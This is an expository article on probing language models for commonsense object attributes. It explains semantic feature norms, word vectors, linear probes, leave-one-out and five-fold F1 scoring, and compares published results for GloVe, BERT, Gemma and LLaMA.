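# Probing language models for commonsense object attributes, and how far the results can be trusted

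## Semantic norms, word representations and probes

Probing is a method for finding out what information a language model holds in its internal numbers. A language model is a program that learns to predict words from large amounts of text. It represents each word it reads as a vector, an ordered list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. People know that lemons are yellow, and a researcher might ask whether the vector for "lemon" also carries that fact. None of the numbers is labelled "yellow", so researchers take the vectors of several hundred objects and train a small classifier to predict which objects are yellow. They then check whether the classifier can pick out yellow objects it was not trained on. If it can, something in the vectors correlates with being yellow.

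Writers seldom mention what every reader already knows, a habit researchers call reporting bias, so a model trained only on text might never learn that lemons are yellow.

### Where the labels come from

Training such a classifier requires data on which objects are yellow, which have tails, which are made of cotton and so on. Psychologists have collected such data since the 1970s by giving people the names of objects and asking them to write down properties. In *AI‐Enhanced Semantic Feature Norms for 786 Concepts*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) trace this practice back to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. The resulting datasets, called semantic norms, record which objects (the things that nouns name, such as zebra or shirt) have which attributes (properties, such as *has a tail*). Psychologists call objects "concepts" and attributes "features".

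The McRae norms, published in 2005 and named after the psychologist Ken McRae, cover 541 objects and draw on about 725 participants. Each participant received a booklet of 20 to 24 nouns with ten blank lines per noun, and about 30 people worked on each object, according to Antal and de Almeida (2026) in *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects*. Participants were told to think of how a thing looks, sounds, smells, feels or tastes, what it is made of, what it is for and where it comes from, according to the instructions reprinted by Reuter (2024) in *Salient semantics*. The instructions included a worked example for "duck", with attributes such as *is a bird*, *waddles*, *has webbed feet* and *is edible*. The dataset includes an attribute for an object only if at least five people named it. Lucy and Gauthier (2017), in *Are distributional representations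 ready for the real world?*, count 2,526 attributes in all.

The CSLB norms, the other large set used in probing work, are named after the Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain in Cambridge. Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013), in *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*, modelled them on McRae's and reused most of McRae's objects. They cover 638 objects and 2,725 attributes, collected online from 123 participants, again with 30 per object. For each noun, participants chose a relation from a menu (*is*, *has*, *does*, *made of*, or an open field) and completed it, at least five times. Software and then human editors merged different wordings of the same idea. For apple, "tastes good", "is delicious" and "is yummy" all became *is tasty* (Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain, *Property Norms*). The editors also split composite answers, so that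 *has a long neck* counted as *has a neck* too.

CSLB keeps every attribute that at least two people named for an object. In the sample of answers for turtle that Devereux and colleagues print, 23 participants wrote that a turtle has a shell, 18 that it swims and 8 that it is green. Three mentioned a beak, which is enough for CSLB but would have been too few for McRae. Only one wrote that turtles are cold-blooded, which is too few under either rule.

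The answers form a table with a row for each object and a column for each attribute. A cell holds 1 if enough people named the attribute for that object and 0 otherwise. Objects with a 1 are the positives for that attribute, and all others are its negatives. By Lucy and Gauthier's figures, the average CSLB attribute has 3.78 positives among 638 objects, so only about 0.6% of cells hold a 1. Suresh and colleagues point out that participants list a fraction of what they know, so a 0 means only that few people wrote the attribute down. Participants also favour attributes that distinguish an object from similar ones. Reuter remarks that hardly anyone would write *has a kidney* for a human being.

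Different sets of norms do not fully agree either. For the 415 objects that appear in both sets, Devereux and colleagues computed the similarity of every pair of objects, once from McRae's attributes and once from their own, applying the stricter threshold of five to both. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.62. This is clear agreement, but the choice of participants and the habits of editors may still matter a good deal. Antal and de Almeida complain that the menus led to stilted entries, such as *does make choice* for "menu", and that 30 answers per object are few. Their own norms cover 260 pictured objects, with 100 answers for each.

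CSLB sorts its attributes into five types:

| Type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | what one can see | *has whiskers* |
| Other perceptual | touch, taste, smell, hearing | *is juicy* |
| Functional | what an object does or what people do with it | *does chop* |
| Taxonomic | what kind of thing it is | *is a tool* |
| Encyclopedic | other facts about it | *is found on farms* |

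The categories of attributes are not sharply separated. Lucy and Gauthier found *is fresh* and *is filling* among the encyclopedic attributes, and they suspect that some attributes, such as *has a steering wheel*, are both perceptual and conceptual. McRae's scheme is finer than CSLB's, with separate types for colour, motion, sound and taste, and the two schemes sometimes disagree. Some attributes to do with swimming, flying and eating are perceptual in McRae but functional in CSLB. A finding that models do better on functional than on perceptual attributes therefore depends partly on which scheme is used.

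Binder, Conant and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation*, objected that wings and feathers are themselves complicated concepts, no more basic than the bird they are supposed to define. Instead of open lists, they used 65 fixed dimensions of experience, such as brightness, pain, loudness, arm movement and fear, which they selected because the brain probably has distinguishable systems for them. Through a crowdsourcing site, 1,743 people rated one word at a time on these dimensions, on a scale from 0 to 6. The dataset covers 535 English words (534 in some later counts), including verbs and adjectives. Every noun has a rating on every dimension, which avoids the empty cells of the other norms. But the ratings are less detailed. For colour, raters judged how far they thought of a thing as "having a characteristic or defining color". A high rating for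 a lemon would record that lemons have a typical colour, but not that the colour is yellow.

### From words to vectors

A static word vector is one fixed vector per word, whatever sentence the word stands in. The idea behind it goes back to the linguist J. R. Firth, who wrote in 1957: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." GloVe, a method from 2014, puts this into practice by counting. It goes through a large body of text and records how often each word i occurs near each word j. Call this count X_ij. It then adjusts the vectors v until, as nearly as possible,

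v_i · v_j + b_i + b_j = log X_ij

The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and summing the results, and b_i and b_j are correction terms that the method learns for each word. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so "lemon" is near "lime". The slightly older word2vec (2013) gets a similar result by training the vectors to predict the words around a given word. One widely used set of GloVe vectors has 300 entries per word and was trained on 840 billion words of web text.

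Static word vectors are learned from text alone, so anything they encode about a lemon's colour must come from the neighbouring words. Each spelling has one vector, so the seal in a zoo and the seal on an envelope share one. Lucy and Gauthier removed objects with ambiguous names for this sort of reason, along with objects whose names had two words or no vector, which left 597 of CSLB's 638 objects.

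A contextual representation is a vector that a model computes for a word or a sentence in its context. BERT, which Google released in 2018, computes such vectors, as do the much larger models released since. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector much like a static one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every token's vector using information from the other tokens (in models that generate text, only from the earlier ones). After a few layers, the "seal" in a sentence about fish and the "seal" in a sentence about envelopes have different vectors. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers because users see the input and output text but not the vectors in between. BERT has 12 or 24 layers, depending on the version, and each produces its own vector for "lemon".

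BERT's vector for "lemon" therefore depends on the choice of sentence, token and layer, and researchers choose differently. Da and Kasai (2019), in *Cracking the Contextual Commonsense Code*, used one vector for a whole sentence, such as "A shirt is made of cotton." Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, averaged the vectors for the object's name alone over ten sentences.

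### The linear probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes a representation as its input and predicts a label. Researchers usually train a separate probe for each attribute. The linear probe has the formula

p(y = 1 | x) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the object's vector, and y is 1 if the object has the attribute and 0 if not. The vector w holds one weight for each entry of x, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the result can serve as a probability. A result above 0.5 normally counts as a yes.

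Suppose that vectors had only two entries, with (2, −1) for lemon and (−1, 1) for coal, and that training produced w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. For lemon, the weighted sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into 0.82, so the probe classifies lemon as yellow. For coal, the sum is −1.5 + 0.5 − 1 = −2, which gives 0.12. A real probe does the same with vectors of 300 or more entries. Binder's ratings are not yes-or-no labels, so for these Oneata and colleagues leave out the sigmoid and fit the weighted sum directly to the mean rating.

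The language model stays frozen, so training changes only w and b. If training could also change the model, it could add information about the colour of lemons to the vectors, and a good score would then reflect the training rather than what the vectors held beforehand.

Much the same worry is a reason to keep the probe simple. A probe with many layers might work out the attribute itself, and it would be hard to separate what the vector supplied from what the probe added. A weighted sum can add little. With only a handful of positives per attribute, a flexible probe will also overfit, meaning that it learns accidental features of the objects it trained on, and Oneata and colleagues ruled out more elaborate probes for this reason. Even a linear probe with 300 weights is at risk, so Lucy and Gauthier penalized large weights. However, a model may encode an attribute in a way that no weighted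 sum can pick up. Oneata and colleagues cite earlier work in which small neural networks predicted attributes better than a linear classifier did, so a low score from a linear probe does not prove that the information is absent.

### Scoring on held-out objects

A probe can memorise its training objects, so researchers score it on held-out objects. Oneata and colleagues divide the objects into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. Da and Kasai hold out one object at a time, a procedure called leave-one-out.

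Counting the share of correct answers would be a poor way to score the result, since nearly all objects are negatives. Say that 10 of 600 objects are yellow. A probe marks 8 objects as yellow, and 6 of these really are. Its precision, the share of marked objects that deserve the mark, is 6/8 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of yellow objects that it found, is 6/10 = 0.60. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

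F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 = 0.67

The probe made six mistakes, two false alarms and four misses, so its accuracy is 99%. But a classifier that answers no for every object has an accuracy of 98.3%, even though it finds no yellow objects and its F1 is 0. Marking every object as yellow raises recall to 1 but lowers precision to 10/600, which gives an F1 of 0.03.

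### Predictable, used, known

If a probe for *is yellow* reaches a high F1 on held-out objects, the attribute can be predicted from the vector. This is a correlation between vectors and labels, and the probe may be detecting a different attribute that the same objects share. For *tastes good*, which Oneata and colleagues mention, the positive examples are all foods, so a probe that detects food would do fairly well without any information about taste.

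The model may not use the information that a probe finds. A vector might carry colour as a by-product that the later layers ignore, in which case removing it would not change the words the model produces. Testing this requires changing the representation and observing whether the output changes. Da and Kasai ran a weaker test. They matched 193 reading-comprehension questions to 92 attributes and checked whether BERT did worse on questions about attributes with low probe scores. They saw no clear pattern, although BERT was less consistent where the scores were low. The result is weak evidence either way, because there were so few questions per attribute and some of the links were loose, such as the one between using a camera flash and *is dark*.

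To say that the model knows that lemons are yellow is a stronger claim still, and it is less clear what would count as evidence for it. A person who knows this can say so however the question is worded, and can use the fact, for instance to tell a lemon from a lime. Prediction alone does not show knowledge, since a postcode predicts household income fairly well although a postcode cannot know anything. A failed probe does not show that the model lacks the knowledge, either. A model may answer "yellow" every time someone asks about lemons even though a linear probe on its vector for "lemon" finds nothing, because the model encodes the colour in a non-linear form or works it out only when a question requires it.

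## How a leave-one-out attribute classifier works

Leave-one-out testing uses each object once as the test case. Lucy and Gauthier applied it to static word vectors in 2017, and Da and Kasai applied it to BERT in 2019.

### From labels to a score

For the attribute *made of cotton*, for example, the researcher uses its column of 0s and 1s from the table of norms as a label vector, with one entry for each of 597 objects. Each label is then paired with a representation of its object, such as a 300-entry GloVe vector.

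The researcher sets one object aside, say shirt, and trains a linear probe on the other 596. Training searches for the weights w and the constant b that make the following quantity as small as possible:

− Σ_j [ y_j log p_j + (1 − y_j) log(1 − p_j) ] + λ (w_1² + w_2² + … + w_300²)

The sum runs over the 596 training objects, where y_j is the label of object j and p_j is the probability the probe gives for "yes". Only log p_j counts for a cotton object, and only log(1 − p_j) for any other, so the sum grows quickly when the probe is confident and wrong. The term after the plus sign penalises large weights, which helps prevent overfitting. This is known as L2 regularisation, and λ sets its strength. A very large λ pushes all the weights towards zero, so the probe gives every object nearly the same probability.

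The researcher then gives the trained probe the vector for shirt and records its prediction. She returns shirt to the training set, removes the next object and trains a new probe. After 597 rounds, each object has one prediction, made by a probe trained without that object. The 597 probes are very similar because any two of them share 595 training objects.

Here is an example with invented counts. Of the 597 objects, 12 are made of cotton.

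| | Probe answers yes | Probe answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Made of cotton | 9 | 3 |
| Not made of cotton | 4 | 581 |

Precision is 9/13 = 0.69 and recall is 9/12 = 0.75, which gives an F1 of 0.72. Accuracy is 590/597, or 98.8%, against 98.0% for always answering "no". Researchers call the F1 of an attribute's classifier its fit score.

In *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018) ran a leave-one-out test on word2vec vectors with CSLB labels. They used logistic regression with the default settings of the Python library scikit-learn. The fit score was 0.83 for *has wheels*, 0.56 for *made of cotton* and only 0.08 for *has pips or seeds*. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units scored 0.46 on *has pips or seeds*, so the vectors held more information about that attribute than the logistic regression had used.

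### Why F1 needs all the predictions at once

Precision and recall are shares of a group, and a single object is not much of a group. The difficulty is easiest to see if one writes F1 directly in terms of counts, as Forman and Scholz do in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of true positives (cotton objects that the probe found), FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. If the formula were applied to each left-out object separately, a cotton object that the probe found would give 2/2 = 1, and a miss or a false alarm would give 0. An object correctly classified as not cotton would give 0/0, which is undefined. In the invented example, this happens for 581 of the 597 objects.

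No way of averaging these values gives a sensible result. Counting the undefined cases as zero gives 9/597, or 0.015. Skipping them gives 9/16, or 0.56. Some software skips every test set in which precision or recall is undefined, which leaves only the nine successes and an average of 1. The researcher therefore adds up the counts over all 597 rounds and computes F1 once, which gives 0.72. Forman and Scholz point out that accuracy does not have this problem, because the average of the separate accuracies equals the accuracy over all predictions when the test sets are the same size.

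### What the method offers when positives are few

An attribute with five positives leaves little to test on. If a researcher held out one random fifth of the objects, the test set would contain none of the five about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and recall would be undefined. Leave-one-out testing uses each of the five as a test case once, while keeping the other four for training. It also involves no random split, so two researchers with the same vectors, labels and settings should get the same score.

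The drawback is computing time. With 775 attributes and 597 objects, the full procedure requires 462,675 probes, and comparing several penalties multiplies that number. But logistic regressions of this size train quickly, and the same vectors can be reused.

Sommerauer and Fokkens chose leave-one-out testing because their dataset was small, even though they only used attributes with at least 20 positive examples. The small dataset and the testing method together kept them from tuning their classifiers. They planned to switch to ordinary training and test sets once they had collected more labels.

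### Lucy and Gauthier's design

Lucy and Gauthier asked whether word vectors encode perceptual attributes as well as they encode functional and taxonomic ones. They formed their hypotheses in a pilot on the McRae norms, then tested them on CSLB. The vectors were GloVe trained on web text, GloVe trained on Wikipedia and news, and word2vec trained on news. They analysed only attributes with at least five positives, which left 267 in McRae and 775 in CSLB, so the CSLB scores cover fewer than a third of its 2,725 attributes.

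The right strength for the penalty may differ from one attribute to the next, so Lucy and Gauthier chose λ separately for each. For attribute i, they looked for the λ_i that maximizes

L_i(λ_i) = (1/|f_i|) Σ_{j in f_i} [ log p_{−j}(y_j = 1 | x_j) + (1/(n − |f_i|)) Σ_{k not in f_i} log p_{−j}(y_k = 0 | x_k) ]

Here f_i is the set of positives, |f_i| is their number, n is the number of objects, and p_{−j} is the classifier trained with penalty λ_i on all objects except j. The first term in the square brackets is the log-probability of a correct "yes" for the left-out positive. The second is the average log-probability of a correct "no" over all the negatives. Both terms use p_{−j}, so only positives are left out, and each classifier has trained on the negatives it scores. An attribute with 12 positives therefore needs 12 classifiers for each candidate λ rather than 597.

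The objective is class-balanced, meaning that the 12 positives together carry as much weight as the 585 negatives. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a very strong penalty gives every object a probability of 0.02, the share of positives, while a weaker penalty gives each cotton object 0.6 and each of the others 0.1. The second classifier is better for finding cotton, because the first gives every object the same probability. But if each object counted equally, the first would score higher, with an average log-probability of −0.098 against −0.114. The balanced objective is −3.93 for the first and −0.62 for the second, so it selects the weaker penalty.

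The balancing concerns only the choice of λ. Lucy and Gauthier mention no extra weight for positives in the training itself.

Lucy and Gauthier do not state whether they computed their published F1 scores from predictions for left-out objects or from the predictions of a final classifier trained on all 597 objects. Their notation suggests the final classifier, since the formula for the predictions lacks the subscript that marks a left-out object. Da and Kasai, however, describe the same scores as based on leave-one-out testing. The two methods could give very different scores. With 300 weights and a weak penalty, a classifier can reproduce a handful of positive labels in its training data even if the labels were assigned at random, so a high score on training objects would reveal little about what the vectors encode.

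### Da and Kasai's version for BERT

Da and Kasai kept the logistic regression and the leave-one-out testing but changed the input, using 300-entry GloVe vectors in one run and vectors from the larger version of BERT in another. The word "shirt" has one GloVe vector, but its BERT vector differs for each attribute because they gave BERT whole sentences that name both the object and the attribute.

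Da and Kasai call the average result over all left-out objects "leave-one-out accuracy", but then name F1 as their measure of fit. F1 has no useful value for a single object, so they presumably pooled the predictions, though they do not describe this step. They preferred F1 on the grounds that the imbalance between positives and negatives does not affect it. This is true only in the sense that a classifier that always answers "no" scores zero.

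Their classifier used an L2 penalty with a coefficient of 1.0 and the lbfgs optimizer, a standard algorithm that improves the weights in rounds. They list a limit of 200 rounds and a tolerance of 0.0001, the usual setting for stopping early once further rounds barely help. They also tried other classifier types and saw no significant difference.

The same penalty coefficient, λ = 1.0, applied to every attribute and both kinds of vector, whereas Lucy and Gauthier had chosen a penalty for each attribute. The same coefficient can restrain a classifier more on one set of vectors than on another, because its effect depends on the vectors' scale. If every entry of a vector were ten times larger, weights a tenth of the size would produce the same predictions, and the penalty on them would be a hundred times smaller. BERT's vectors and GloVe's differ in scale and also in length (1,024 entries against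 300), so some of the gap between their scores might come from the penalty. Choosing λ separately for each set of vectors would have reduced this risk.

Da and Kasai write that CSLB has 638 attributes, of which they kept 597, but both figures are numbers of objects. CSLB has 2,725 attributes. Da and Kasai do not say how many attributes they scored or mention a minimum number of positives, so it is hard to tell how many attributes with only two or three positives were included in their medians.

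### Repeated five-fold splits

Other researchers replaced leave-one-out testing with larger test sets. Derby, Miller and colleagues (2018) did so in *Using sparse semantic embeddings learned from multimodal text and image data*, a year after Lucy and Gauthier's paper. They compared vectors learned from text, from images and from both, using CSLB labels and five stratified folds. Each fold holds a similar share of the positives and serves once as the test set. With 12 cotton objects and 585 others, two folds would get three cotton objects each, the other three would get two each, and every fold would get 117 of the others.

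Derby and colleagues kept the minimum of five positives, which is just enough to put one in each test set. They also kept the L2 penalty, but in training they weighted each class in inverse proportion to its frequency. In the cotton example, an error on a positive would count about 50 times as much as an error on a negative. This weighting makes a classifier more likely to predict "yes", so it will usually find more of the positives but also raise more false alarms.

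In more recent work, Oneata and colleagues ran the five-fold procedure twice with different random divisions, which gives ten F1 scores per attribute. They averaged the ten and subtracted the score they would expect from guessing. Their test sets could be larger because they had 1,854 objects, which the language model GPT-4o had labeled. *Lays eggs*, for instance, had 83 positives. They used no penalty, only a limit of 1,000 rounds of training. If some weighted sum perfectly separates the positives from the negatives in the training data, an unpenalized logistic regression has no best solution, because larger weights always improve the fit slightly. The result then depends partly on where the optimizer stops.

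Training ten probes per attribute takes much less computation than training 597, and the spread of the ten scores gives some idea of how much the result depends on the split. But each probe trains on fewer positives, nine or ten of the 12 cotton objects where leave-one-out testing would use at least 11. Derby and colleagues, like Oneata and colleagues, also computed F1 for each test set and averaged the scores. Forman and Scholz found that this biases the result when positives are rare, and recommend adding up the counts from all the test sets before computing F1, as in leave-one-out testing. The bias can go in either direction. In one of their examples, a text-classification task with 15 positives among 1,504 items and four folds, the average of the four F1 scores was 0.69, while the pooled counts gave 0.58. In another, the classifier found no positives in one of the folds, and the average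 was 0.67 against a pooled score of 0.77.

For these reasons, fit scores from different papers are hard to compare, even when the vectors have the same name. Derby and colleagues report an average of 0.37 for GloVe over all attributes, while Da and Kasai report a median of 0.46. But Derby and colleagues trained their own GloVe vectors on Wikipedia, weighted the classes and averaged over folds, while Da and Kasai used ready-made vectors and left out one object at a time. Any of these choices could account for the difference.

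## The case that language models encode most everyday attributes

The most optimistic reading of fit scores is that a model trained only on text learns vectors from which a weighted sum can recover most of the attributes people list for objects. This works even for objects the probe was not trained on, and works better as language models improve.

Text can contain evidence for a fact that no sentence in it states, so a model may learn the fact despite reporting bias. Few writers mention that shirts are made of cotton, but many write about washing, ironing and shrinking shirts, and they use the same verbs for sheets and towels. A vector that summarises these contexts could put shirts close to other cotton things, and a linear probe would then need only a few examples to separate cotton things from kettles and zebras.

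Supporters can add that fit scores may be too low. If participants forgot to list a true attribute, a probe that predicts it loses points for a correct answer. A linear probe also misses whatever the model encodes in a non-linear form. However, category shortcuts can make scores too high.

### BERT against GloVe in 2019

Da and Kasai found median fit scores of 46.1 out of 100 for GloVe and 82.7 for BERT-large, the 24-layer version of BERT. For an attribute with 12 positives, a score of 46 could mean that the probe finds six of them and raises eight false alarms. A score of 83 could mean that it finds ten, with two false alarms.

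Probes of BERT scored the maximum of 100 on many attributes, including *has a bushy tail*, *does grow on trees*, *does chop* and *is citrus*. A score of 100 means the probe found every positive example with no false positives. Some of the largest gains over GloVe were for physical attributes such as *made of wood*, *does lock* and *has a top*. Scores for *is creepy* and *is strong* stayed low.

Some of the 37-point gap may come from a difference in inputs, however. Only BERT received sentences that named the attribute, such as "A shirt is made of cotton", so its vector could reflect how plausible the sentence is as well as what the model encodes about shirts.

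### The ConceptNet test

BERT's median still fell 17 points short of the maximum. Da and Kasai asked whether the shortfall came from BERT's vectors or from the logistic regression, which might be too simple to extract everything in them. To find out, they added information from ConceptNet, a public database that links words by labelled relations such as *antonym* and *related to*. For each pair of object and attribute, they searched the database for a relation between the two, choosing one at random if there were several. If they found one, they extended BERT's vector with a short list of numbers representing that type of relation.

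ConceptNet information alone gave a median of only 23.2, since the database does not cover every pair. Combined with BERT's vectors, it gave 90.7, eight points more than BERT alone. Da and Kasai took this as support for the hypothesis that the features are missing from BERT itself. They reasoned that the classifier had not held the score down, since the same kind of classifier did better with more information.

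A higher score after adding ConceptNet does not show that BERT's vector lacked the information. The ConceptNet lookup used both the object and the attribute, so a link between "shirt" and "cotton" nearly gives away the label. Such a clue will help a logistic regression even if BERT's vector already contains the same information in a form the regression cannot use. Suppose an attribute applied to exactly those objects for which two entries of BERT's vector had the same sign. Those two entries would determine the label for every object, but no weighted sum of them could separate the positives from the negatives, so adding the ConceptNet clue would still raise the score.

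A better test would train a more flexible probe on the same BERT vectors alone. Da and Kasai report that other types of classifier made no significant difference, which is therefore more relevant than the ConceptNet result, but they give no scores for those classifiers. Sommerauer and Fokkens found that, with static vectors, a small neural network did far better than logistic regression on *has pips or seeds*. If the same is true of BERT, its vectors encode more than the median of 82.7 suggests, which would support the optimistic view.

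### Text models and image models in 2025

Oneata and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and about three times as many objects. They started from the McRae attributes, dropped those with fewer than five objects and merged near-duplicates such as *used by soldiers* and *used by the army*, which left 278 attributes. They took 1,854 objects from THINGS, a collection of photographed everyday objects, and used GPT-4o to label their attributes. The score is the average F1 over ten train-test splits, minus the F1 expected from guessing.

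To compare learning from text with learning from images, they also trained the same probes on image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a vector. They represented each object by the average of the vectors for its photographs. The table lists some of their results, again on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Learned from | F1 above chance |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | images with captions | 50.1 |
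| Gemma-2B | text | 49.8 |
| Swin-V2 | images | 47.0 |
| DeBERTa v3 | text | 45.5 |
| Numberbatch (static) | text and ConceptNet | 44.1 |
| FastText (static) | text | 40.2 |
| GloVe (static) | text | 39.1 |
| SigLIP with random weights | nothing | 15.4 |

Gemma-2B, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters, came within 0.3 points of the best image encoder. This is good evidence for the optimistic view, because it means a model trained only on text can support these predictions about as well as one trained on pictures. Gemma did best on Binder's ratings, which run from 0 to 6. Its typical error was 0.67, compared with 0.71 for SigLIP and 0.89 for GloVe, though only 155 of Binder's words were also in THINGS.

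Numberbatch, which combines GloVe and word2vec vectors with information from ConceptNet, also helps interpret the ConceptNet test. It has one vector per word, so the probe gets no clue about the particular attribute being tested, but it still scored five points more than GloVe. ConceptNet therefore seems to help even when the lookup cannot reveal the label, although some of the gain may come from word2vec.

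A probe on SigLIP with random weights scores 15 points above chance, because even an untrained encoder passes on some information about the colours and shapes in a photograph. About 35 of the trained SigLIP's 50 points therefore depend on training. Oneata and colleagues report no results for an untrained language model, so the equivalent figure for Gemma is unknown.

Whether these scores justify the word "most" depends on how accurate a probe must be for an attribute to count as encoded. Before the subtraction for chance, Gemma's average F1 was 61.2, with a precision of 68.7 and a recall of 57.2. At these rates, a probe for an attribute with 100 positives would find 57 of them and raise 26 false alarms. At GloVe's average rates, it would find 51 and raise 47 false alarms, so Gemma's advantage is mainly fewer false alarms. Both results are far better than guessing, but a probe that misses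 about four in ten positives has recovered the attribute only in part.

Scores also varied widely between attributes, which the averages don't show. Gemma scored 75.7 above chance on *has 4 legs* and 71.8 on *tastes sweet*, but only 51.0 on *is dangerous* and 49.7 on *made of wood*. The easiest attribute for all the models was *is mammal*, and the hardest was *different sizes*. Some mistakes look like overgeneralisation from similar objects. For example, the probes for Gemma and three image or image-text encoders all classified the kangaroo as having four legs. Oneata and colleagues found that attributes confined to one category of object tended to score higher.

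### How much better are contextual vectors?

Gemma leads GloVe by about 11 points, far less than the 37 points that separated BERT from GloVe in 2019. The correction for chance takes the same amount off every model's score, so it does not explain the smaller gap. The two experiments use different labels, objects and ways of splitting the objects, and Da and Kasai report medians while Oneata and colleagues report means.

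The input may matter more than any of these. Oneata and colleagues took the vector for the object's name from ten sentences that GPT-4o had written about the object. Some of these sentences may have mentioned an attribute, but GPT-4o did not write them to pair the object with the attribute being tested. Such mentions seem to have helped only a little, since in a trial with 50 sentences per object, Gemma scored 44.4 with ordinary sentences and 43.8 when GPT-4o was told to avoid the object's attributes. Under these conditions BERT-base, the 12-layer version, scored 33.8 and GPT-2 scored 31.0, both below GloVe's 39.1. BERT-base is smaller than the model that Da and Kasai used, but size alone seems unlikely to explain the change from a lead of 37 points to a deficit of five. The low scores also do not prove that BERT encodes less than GloVe, because Gemma's own score varied between 18.8 and 49.8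 depending on how Oneata and colleagues extracted its vectors, and they put less effort into finding a good method for BERT.

Static vectors also performed well on facts that did not come from norms. Henlein and Mehler (2022), in *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?*, trained classifiers to predict which room an object belongs in, which larger object a part belongs to and which action involves an object. They took the rooms from videos of real interiors, the parts from an online picture dictionary and the actions from the how-to website WikiHow. For the contextual models, they put each word into short, neutral sentences such as "This is a toothbrush." They scored the predictions by distance correlation, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely the predicted associations follow the real ones. The best results across all models and classifiers were as follows.

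| Relation | Best static model | Best contextual model |
|---|---|---|
| Object and room | 0.70 (fastText) | 0.78 (BERT) |
| Part and whole | 0.65 (GloVe) | 0.62 (GPT-J) |
| Object and action | 0.68 (fastText) | 0.73 (BERT-large) |

The pattern is the same with the linear classifier alone, with contextual models six or seven points ahead on rooms and actions and six points behind on parts. The data covered only five rooms, six composite objects and six actions, and each figure in the table is the best of many attempts, so a difference of 0.03 means little. Still, none of these differences is close to the near-doubling of 2019.

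These results support the optimistic view mainly by suggesting that text yields vectors that predict a wide range of attributes. Even the static vectors of 2014 have much of this ability. Newer models are better, but only moderately so when the input does not single out the attribute being tested.

### Fine-tuning on the norms

A model can also learn from the norms directly. In *Transformer Networks of Human Conceptual Knowledge* (2021), Bhatia and Richie fine-tuned BERT-base to judge whether sentences such as "cat has fur" are true. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights, here all 110 million of them. They took the true sentences from the McRae and CSLB norms and a set of category norms, and made the false ones by substituting another object ("tractor has fur") or reversing the order ("fur has cat"). Half of the dataset's 491,284 sentences were true, so guessing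 would give an accuracy of about 50%.

The fine-tuned model classified 86% of sentences correctly when the object was new to it and 87% when the attribute was new. When Bhatia and Richie held out whole categories, such as birds or fruits, accuracy was still 78%. Most of the drop came from true sentences that the model classified as false.

Fine-tuning changed the model, so these figures do not measure what BERT had already encoded. Bhatia and Richie ran two comparisons that help separate the contributions of pretraining and fine-tuning. In one, they kept BERT's input vectors but randomised its other weights before fine-tuning. On held-out categories, this version did no better than a simple measure of how similar the GloVe vectors for object and attribute are. The full model's ability to generalise to new categories must therefore depend a good deal on its earlier training on text.

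In the other comparison, they froze BERT and trained a logistic regression on its vector for the whole sentence. This also did worse than the full model. But a single regression had to judge sentences about any attribute, which is much harder than the usual task of probing for one attribute. The result is therefore weak evidence against the claim that linear probes can recover most attributes.

Bhatia and Richie also compared their model with Feature2Vec, an earlier method that uses the norms to learn a vector for each attribute and places it among GloVe's word vectors. If people had listed 12 attributes for a held-out object, for example, the researchers took each model's 12 highest-ranked attributes and counted how many were on the human list. BERT matched 37% of the listed attributes in McRae and 43% in CSLB, while Feature2Vec matched 35% and 44%. Once both models had learned from the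 norms, BERT had no clear advantage over static vectors, even though its input contained both the object and the attribute.

Some of the model's apparent errors were correct answers. It classified "axe is made of metal" and "woodpecker has a beak" as true, but both were labelled false because no participant had listed these attributes for these objects. Bhatia and Richie showed 19 people 100 sentences labelled false, the 50 that the model rated most likely to be true and the 50 it rated least likely. On average, 78% of these people accepted a sentence from the first group and 10% a sentence from the second. Because the sample contains only extreme cases, it cannot show how many errors in the whole dataset are of this kind, but it supports the argument that incomplete norms make scores too low.

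### Larger models

Gemma-2B is small by 2026 standards, and BERT is smaller. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested LLaMA3-70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters. They compared its vectors with human ratings of objects within a category, such as animals rated for size or danger.

Their method requires no trained probe. For the size of animals, they gave the model a prompt with the two extremes, whale and ant, as examples and then asked it to rate each of the other animals. They recorded the vector v that the model computed for each animal and formed a scale by subtraction:

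size scale = v(whale) − v(ant)

They predicted larger sizes for animals whose vectors aligned more closely with this scale, then correlated the predicted order with the order in the human ratings.

The median correlation across 52 combinations of category and attribute was 0.82, and 48 of the combinations had correlations above 0.5. The weakest result was for clothing rated by age. LLaMA's vectors also beat GloVe's for most combinations. The evidence is strong in two respects. The method uses no trained classifier that could overfit to a handful of positives. All the objects in a comparison also belong to the same category, so a model cannot succeed merely by distinguishing animals from tools, although it might still use finer groups such as birds and fish.

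However, the prompt named the attribute to rate, and the vectors were taken from the model just before it gave a rating. GloVe's vectors were produced without a prompt. As with Da and Kasai's sentences, the comparison therefore mixes what the model encodes about an object with what it can infer when the input mentions the attribute. The result shows that a large text-trained model can produce a vector that reflects an animal's size when the prompt asks about size, but not that the model's vector for "whale" encodes size in every context.

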